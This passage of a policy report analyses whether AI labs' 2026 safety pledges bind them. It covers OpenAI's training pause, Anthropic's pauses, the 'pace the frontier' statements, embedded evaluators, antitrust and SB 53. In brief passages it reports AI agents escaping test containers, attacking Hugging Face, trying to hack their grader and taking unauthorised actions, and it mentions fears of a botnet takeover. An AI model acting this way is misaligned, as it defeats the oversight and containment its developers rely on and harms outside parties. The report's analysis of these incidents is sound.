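The Hugging Face incident explains the two-week pause better than the threshold does. OpenAI itself linked the pause to the incident, and its staff were discussing slower testing before the company had announced anything about Astra. It would have been reckless to keep training models in an environment they had just shown they could escape.

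OpenAI's leaders were also worried about misalignment. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", a remark Mowshowitz quoted on 20 August. This fits OpenAI's stated reason for holding back the largest run, which was that it wanted "more evidence of alignment". The company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests that its leaders did not think they were merely following the existing framework.

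Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, thought self-interest was enough to explain the pause. He argued that models that keep hacking their way out of their containers are less useful and expose a company to lawsuits, so any sensible business would stop and fix them. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that OpenAI had little choice, but objected to Saxe's conclusion that the system was working. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had been less careful than even its own interests required, and was now correcting that.

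Public pressure probably had less effect on the first stops, which came soon after the incident, than on what came later. By 10 August Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, and American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu (2026). OpenAI may also have been considering its legal duties to follow its published framework.

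The threshold did have some effect of its own. On 7 August, because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended monitoring from training and testing to every use of the model with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra. It told the public the day after reaching its conclusion, although the framework requires disclosure only for major releases. Without a threshold, OpenAI might well have fixed its test environments and said nothing about how dangerous its next model was.

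OpenAI would probably have stopped some training in the summer of 2026 even without the framework. The framework probably made the company protect Astra more strictly and delay some of the work on it for longer. This binding effect is modest, and the incident makes it hard to measure, because many of the same security improvements would have both responded to the incident and met the framework's requirements.

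### Anthropic paused as well

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it had dropped its general promise to pause. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during cyber tests. On 1 September it revealed that it had paused some work afterwards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

The company had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models. Most of that training had resumed by September, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet predefined security criteria before returning to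 its previous work.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had similar accidents and paused similar kinds of training for similar lengths of time, though only OpenAI had a written threshold that called for a halt. This is the best evidence that the accidents would have caused a pause even without the threshold. It is only one comparison, and Anthropic still had a safety framework with other commitments, but most of the pledges in this report don't allow a comparison this good.

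The labs differed more in what they told people. OpenAI announced its stops while some were still in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position in mid-August was that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But Anthropic's own pauses followed incidents it had disclosed in July, so some had probably begun by mid-August. Anthropic told Axios in September that it had used the pauses to harden its test environments and set up real-time monitoring. It may have seen this as routine repair work rather than a pause for safety, but readers in August would have wanted to know about it.

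### Was it publicity?

A company that calls its next product too dangerous to release normally is also advertising how powerful it is. OpenAI had a particular reason to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for defending against hackers as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The Critical rating signaled to potential buyers that Astra could find flaws other tools missed, and the restrictions made access to its full abilities scarce.

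Mowshowitz thought it reasonable for a sceptic to expect the pause to be a "nothingburger", or mostly things OpenAI would have had to do anyway. He was also suspicious of people who treated it as proof that the company had been responsible all along. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster that the labs had been warning everyone else about the need for safeguards for more than a year, "and they didn't do it themselves". He wanted outside oversight.

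The publicity argument explains the 7 August announcement better than the 18 August one. Few customers would be attracted by the second, in which OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had missed some training runs that needed it and that it wanted stronger evidence its models would behave. Mowshowitz, who has often criticised the company, concluded that the pauses were more than talk because they slowed both Astra and its planned successor, but he added that nobody outside the company could verify by how much.

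### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figures. Its customers seem not to have waited long, since it released Astra 27 days after saying that the model might be Critical. Altman, who endorsed slower development across the industry in September, had said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Those later models can't have been delayed much either, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out within about three months of the restart.

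The monitoring could take up more computing than the pause did. It adds roughly 20% overhead, though OpenAI says this varies a lot. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves five-sixths of them for the work being monitored. Over a year, this takes away as much computing as stopping the same work for almost nine weeks, compared with two weeks for the pause. OpenAI also extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

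Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he gave no amount. If he was right, OpenAI responded to an attack by its own models by freeing computing power for alignment within weeks, which it had reportedly failed to do in the first year of its 20% pledge.

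## The September 2026 calls to slow down, and what the labs did next

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the leaders of four competing labs said AI development should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m.

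Berkowitz called it the day when industry moguls "vowed to limit themselves". They had promised much less than that.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had even tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

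Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying. If slowing down added a year or two before models became critically capable, he argued, researchers could use that time to reduce the risk greatly.

He proposed three steps:

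1. Each leading lab gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

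Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second depended on its rivals and the third on governments. Amodei also said the democracies could slow down by themselves only as far as their labs' lead over Chinese labs allowed.

By "pacing" he meant that labs should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He was not asking labs to stop training models, and he expected that progress "will still seem fast". METR later estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier trend. At that rate, Anthropic could slow down by a third and still be moving about 27% faster than the earlier trend.

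### What each leader promised

Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reprinted Altman's post, and Berkowitz quoted the others. Sorted by type, their main statements look like this:

| Speaker | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models | Request, addressed to Anthropic too |
| Amodei | Progress "will still seem fast" | Forecast |
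| Amodei | Anthropic is committing to embedded evaluators "now" | Unconditional promise |
| Amodei | Labs in democracies should agree on limits | Request, or at most a conditional promise |
| Amodei | Governments should coordinate worldwide | Request |
| Altman | OpenAI "will do the same" about evaluators | Unconditional promise with no date |
| Altman | OpenAI will have "more to share soon" | Forecast |
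| Altman | OpenAI won't go public in 2026 | Unconditional promise with a date |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Agreement only |
| Hassabis | The "direction is correct" but the details need work | Agreement only |

None of the unconditional promises was about slowing down. A lab could give evaluators access and remain private while training models as fast as before.

Altman's statement about going public was the easiest to check. He told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale that could raise a lot of money might be a sacrifice, but OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race at the time, with two profitable quarters in a row.

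Musk made no commitment, and his record is a reason not to read much into his agreement. Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He launched xAI a few months later.

### Why nobody promised to slow down alone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing.

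An invented example shows when public agreement could help. Two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. If both race, each gets 0. If both slow down, each gets 3, because the technology is safer. A lab that slows down alone gets −6, because it loses its position.

The outcome depends on what a lab gets by racing while its rival slows down. If it gets 5, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and friendly statements don't change that. If it gets only 1, because its leaders also fear an accident, the better choice depends on q, the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is then worth 3q − 6(1 − q) on average and racing is worth q, so slowing down is better when q is above 75%.

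In the second case, statements like those of 12 September could help, because each leader who agrees in public may make the others more confident that they wouldn't be slowing down alone. But public agreement can't show which labs intend to slow down. A lab that intends to race would post the same message, since it gets 1 if its rival slows down and 0 if its rival races.

If every important lab had embedded evaluators, each could learn whether the others had slowed down. Amodei called such evaluators the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable.

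### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept this promise quickly. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

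The new terms were better than those for METR's earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, and METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating had its own terms.

| | Review of the August Risk Report | Study of AI acceleration | Embedded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Internal data, plus interviews with staff | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk assessors |
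| Could Anthropic stop publication? | Yes | METR could freely share its main conclusions | No |
| What Anthropic could remove | Anything | Any information that was not public | Material in categories agreed beforehand |

Anthropic could have blocked the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", but it removed nothing from the review. However, it cut the acceleration study heavily, probably because outsiders who see more also see more that would help competitors. Giving evaluators better access therefore doesn't automatically give the public more information.

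METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. This protection is useful because readers at least know what they are taking on trust. But under the embedded terms, Anthropic decides which information falls into the protected categories.

The pledge may have changed Anthropic's conduct less than the quick follow-through suggests. METR's eleven-week acceleration study came out on 5 November, so it must have started by late August, before Amodei's essay. Anthropic was already showing METR internal data when he made the promise. The essay probably helped turn a single study into a standing arrangement with published terms, and made that arrangement more embarrassing to end.

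Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, doubts that the arrangement can work. Amodei had compared it to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He thought a better comparison was Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

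His other objection was about money. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who do similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs at the company, but if Anthropic pays them as much as its own staff, they depend on the company they are judging. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who thinks METR has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked".

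Anthropic has answered part of this by saying that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, though the pay gap remains. So far METR has not behaved like a captured auditor, since it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast its research was speeding up. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can report that Anthropic hasn't slowed down but can't make it slow down.

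Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said that evaluators need suitable expertise and consistent methods as well as access, or nobody can compare their results. They also have to test the software around a model, because good software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence. If governments acted on such a proposal, that could answer some of Karpf's objections.

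### Did the other labs let evaluators in?

Altman's promise that OpenAI would "do the same" had no deadline, so OpenAI had not broken it by early December. By then, the six companies in the White House Accord, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to engage an outside auditor by 31 December. That was a step toward Amodei's proposal of continuing access to the training process as well as to finished models, but an auditor may visit once a year and see only what the company prepares.

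In November, Amodei reviewed progress on this step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He cited Anthropic's own evaluators and the accord, which he said advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI could settle the matter by naming its evaluators and disclosing what they may see and publish, and what the company may remove.

### Did anyone slow down?

After 12 September the labs went on releasing models and, in Anthropic's case, preparing to sell shares.

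| Date in 2026 | What happened | Does it suggest slower development? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | No, but it would make a slowdown easier to check |
| 26 October | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public | No |
| Late October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads one ranking of models | No |
| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met its threshold for accelerating research | No, it suggests the opposite |
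| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are available | No |
| November | Amodei publishes his second essay | Perhaps, because of an internal limit at Anthropic |
| 24 November | Axios reports on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic | It suggests slower releases, perhaps without slower development |

The ranking comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. OpenAI released its two Astra versions less than three months apart. Google appears to be releasing models faster. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), in The News International, reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Amodei had given the same process as his first reason for slowing down.

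Release dates are poor evidence of whether the labs slowed down. Labs had probably done much of the work on that autumn's models before the essay appeared, so a decision to slow down in September might not affect releases until 2027. A lab can also release less while training just as fast, by keeping its best models for its own use.

Something like this may have been happening already. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest ones. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

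OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Both statements are forecasts, and neither company said what would make it stop. A lab could even progress faster while withholding a model from customers, if it uses that model to speed up its own research.

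The plans to go public are weak evidence about the pace of research. Karpf thought Amodei was genuinely concerned but clearly put commercial ambition first, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic filed to go public six weeks after the essay. But the timing of a share sale need not affect the pace of training. The sale matters more later, because investors who have paid for fast growth will object to a pause that costs revenue.

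Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. OpenAI's hold on its largest training run in August is a good example because it applied to a particular run, had a stated reason, and ended on a known date. Evaluators could check such dates against the lab's original plans. METR could also repeat its measurement at Anthropic. If the speed-up fell from 1.9 to, say, 1.3, that would be consistent with deliberate pacing, but a shortage of chips or ideas could have the same effect, so evaluators would also need to see the lab's decisions.

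### Amodei's second essay

In November Amodei moved from a plan for the industry to an outline for legislation. He wanted any law on advanced AI to include at least five things:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- embedded evaluators;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without effective human control;
- rules for pacing the frontier in general.

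Anthropic had also taken what he called "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", which he hoped to formalise over time. One of them concerned the speed limit, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a 14-day version is already running inside Anthropic. This is the closest thing to a unilateral slowdown in either essay. Outsiders can learn little from the 14-day figure unless they also know how fast Anthropic would have moved without the limit and who can waive it.

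His wording was weaker than in September, when Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to evaluators. In November it had taken first steps that it hoped to formalise, which leaves it free to change them. After its experience with the pause commitment, Anthropic may be trying not to promise more than it will keep. That is more honest, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

Amodei made one conditional promise. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had been met. In the same passage he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

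Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei describes it as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds commercially with responsible practices and so pushes its rivals to copy them. For example, he tells recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice after a few recruits do this.

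This effect of reputation on hiring gives labs a reason to keep pledges that researchers care about. But Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He did not think the trade was worth it, because he considered Anthropic's standards "still woefully inadequate".

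### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If rivals agree to make less of something or to delay new products, their customers usually end up with less choice and higher prices. A company may decide by itself to slow down, and several may do so at the same time, as long as they haven't agreed to it.

This complicates Amodei's second step. The most useful promise in the two-lab example would be "we will slow down if you do", because it removes the risk of slowing down alone, but it also looks most like an offer to form a cartel. A lab can avoid the legal risk by promising to slow down whatever its rivals do, but then it takes on the full risk of slowing down alone.

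On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements alone seem to be weak evidence of such an agreement. Musk had written three words, and Hassabis had said that the details still needed work. The subscribers would need to show that the companies had agreed on something, and the companies' continued releases don't support that claim.

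Even a weak lawsuit can affect what executives say. Their lawyers now have a reason to keep statements about slowing down vague and to remove references to what rivals might do. Vague pledges are harder to enforce, so the suit may make the next ones less useful.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. They may have been talking about different things. A lab can admit evaluators, improve its security or delay its own model without anyone's permission, and OpenAI had done some of this in August. But OpenAI would need legal protection to agree with Google on how fast both companies may advance.

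The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration was hostile to the request and called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also rejected the request and called it "a ruse", though they wanted safety talks to go ahead in another form.

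The exemption's effect on competition would depend on how broad it is. Sharing test results or warnings about dangerous behaviour does it little harm, but an agreement on release dates or the size of training runs could protect the leading labs from newcomers and let them charge more. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most experts who were asked about an exemption opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for labs to share information, but it probably wouldn't be enough for them to agree on a limit on how fast they develop AI. If a law set the limit, each lab could obey it without making an agreement with its rivals.

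### Coordination or a bid for favourable rules?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on the night of 12 September to start pacing themselves before any government acted. Otherwise, he wrote, people would know that the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to shape regulation for their own benefit. He also suggested that it was an "election-season psyop".

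The election theory explains Amodei's motives poorly, because he was already asking in June for government power to stop dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Sacks's test is better because it is based on conduct, but a sincere lab would also fail it. In the two-lab example, a lab that really wants everyone to slow down will still race if it thinks its rival is only 50% likely to join in.

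In his version of the argument, Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them if they get in its way. Rules that require every lab to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has would be a bigger burden on its rivals than on Anthropic. Karpf would rather have outsiders write the rules, and cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

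Parts of the second essay are hard to explain as an attempt to get lenient rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A company trying to limit its obligations would normally ask Congress to override the states. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on both points.

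Neither set of arguments settles what Amodei wants. He could easily believe that slowing down is necessary and also prefer a version that suits his company. The best evidence that he meant at least part of what he said is that Anthropic gave outside evaluators the means to embarrass it, which they have used. Musk's and Hassabis's endorsements are such weak evidence that one can't say much about what either man wants.

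The plan needed government support, which didn't come at first. According to Grech, President Trump called the premise of the essay a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Grech wrote three days later that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed. By the end of the month Trump had signed the White House Accord with Amodei and Musk, but it covers controls and auditors and doesn't limit the pace of development.

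Congress may soon provide a better test of the labs' sincerity. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January. That could make binding rules more likely, although Trump can still veto them. The labs risked little by asking for regulation while it seemed unlikely to pass. If a bill that would actually limit the pace of AI development reaches a vote, they will have to decide whether to support it.

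## Promises that courts and regulators can enforce

A law can make a pledge more likely to hold by adding a penalty to the loss of reputation. In the first section's example, the speaker gained 10 by breaking a pledge and, at a δ of 0.8, lost only 8 in trust, so the pledge failed. If a court might also impose a penalty, the pledge holds as long as the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least 2. With a one-in-five chance, the penalty has to be at least 10.

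No one pays a penalty over a public statement until someone with the right to sue shows that it created a legal duty. Elon Musk tried to show that OpenAI's oldest promise created one.

### OpenAI's promise to be a nonprofit

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that everyone should benefit from its work, that it would try to make its technology open source, and that nobody would run it for private gain. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out this history in her January 2026 ruling, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

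By 2017 OpenAI's founders expected to need more money than donors would give. That September Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also said he would like to continue with it.

Brockman's private notes were less reassuring. In November 2017 he wrote that he did not want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.)

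Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. It then moved all its employees and substantially all of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later. OpenAI could defend each step as a way of paying for its mission, so it is hard to say when it broke its promise, if it did.

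### What the court said about enforcing it

Musk sued in August 2024. The following March, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued. Fortune (2025) reported that she thought the case would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal arrangement that obliges the recipient to use a gift for a particular purpose.

In January 2026 she had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably side with Musk, and she mostly ruled that it could:

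| Alleged promise | Legal claim | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would use Musk's gifts as a nonprofit that shared its technology openly | Breach of charitable trust | A jury could find that Musk had attached these terms |
| Altman and Brockman were still committed to the nonprofit in 2017–18 | Fraud | A jury could find that they meant to deceive him |
| OpenAI had an implied agreement with Musk | Unjust enrichment | The claim could go to trial |
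| Microsoft had interfered with a contract between them | Interference with contract | Dismissed, because Musk had dropped the contract claim it relied on |

She required more than a charity's mission statement to establish a trust. A gift for a specific purpose creates one, even if the organisation already pursues that purpose, but a gift for the organisation's general purposes does not. Musk therefore needed evidence that he had given his money on condition that OpenAI stay open and nonprofit.

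The fraud claim rested on a rule of California law that anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it. A promise made without that intention can be fraud. The rule doesn't cover someone who means a promise and later finds it best to break it. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model is sincere in this sense, so fraud law does little about time inconsistency.

The right to sue was also narrow. California's attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, and so can a few people with a special interest in it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers counted Musk among them because he was a donor, even though his money had passed through intermediaries. OpenAI's users could not sue on that basis because they had not donated, and neither could the public its mission is meant to benefit.

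Musk's case had narrowed to charitable trust and unjust enrichment by the time of the trial, so the jury never considered fraud (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, Altman and Brockman denied wrongdoing. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). They answered only the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

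The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, and the judge suggested that an appeal would be hard to win (Fortune, 2026).

No court has decided whether OpenAI's founding promise was enforceable or whether OpenAI broke it. The January ruling makes it plausible that a donor could enforce such a promise, but it is one trial judge's view and does not bind other courts.

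The time limit for suing makes it harder to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. He said he understood its full extent only in 2023, but he had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Because the first signs of trouble provide little evidence, a donor may wait for more and miss the deadline.

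### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about 26%.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to oppose its recapitalization plan in court. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Rob Bonta said he had investigated for a year and a half and negotiated extensively. He had secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

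Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published more detailed conditions:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

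These conditions are much easier to enforce than a promise to benefit humanity. They specify who has the power to stop a release, and they give a public official a reason to intervene if OpenAI takes that power away. But they don't oblige the committee to use that power. Delaware required only two of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange that, so most of the directors could sit on both boards.

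The public benefit corporation's legal duty is weaker. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, so the people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue.

### How SB 53 makes a safety framework binding

California took a more direct approach with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duties work in this order:

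1. The developer publishes a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally.
2. It must then comply with what it has published.
3. It must review the framework every year. It can change the framework whenever it likes, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
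4. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months.
5. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable.
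6. If it breaks these rules, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty.

This law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company could break its promises about elections, children or military surveillance without violating the law.

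SB 53 mainly obliges a company to follow its current framework or change it openly. It doesn't stop the company from choosing a weaker one. These rules permit what Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment, since it published the new policy and explained its reasons. Companies also have 30 days to publish a change, so it can take effect before outsiders know about it.

The penalty is small for the companies it covers. OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The law doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or many, which could matter more than the maximum penalty. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers also removed the attorney general's power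 to update key definitions, so only the legislature can update them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Anthropic supported the bill.

SB 53's whistleblower protections may be its most useful feature, because outsiders can't see most breaches. Employees can report a lab to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The lab may not gag them or punish them for reporting. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

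These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they don't cover talking to journalists. To be protected, the people who told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI hadn't provided the computing power it pledged would have had to go to officials instead. Even then, they would have been protected only if OpenAI had put that pledge in its framework or the shortage was creating a catastrophic danger.

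SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with a federal agency, or that federal law preempts it. A Pentagon contract could therefore take precedence over a lab's published framework.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required such a model to have misalignment safeguards to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

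OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It believed the model lacked this autonomy. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

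The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led international tests of autonomous work. OpenAI itself said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project also thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

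The ambiguity would give OpenAI only limited help in court. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, but not the duty to comply with the framework. If a court preferred The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken the law even if it sincerely read its own text differently. If the court found both readings reasonable, it might accept OpenAI's, which would reward companies for writing vaguely.

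The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty over the release had followed by early December. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026). The February dispute was about the same safeguards, so an early ruling might have established OpenAI's obligations before the attack.

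### New York and the European Union

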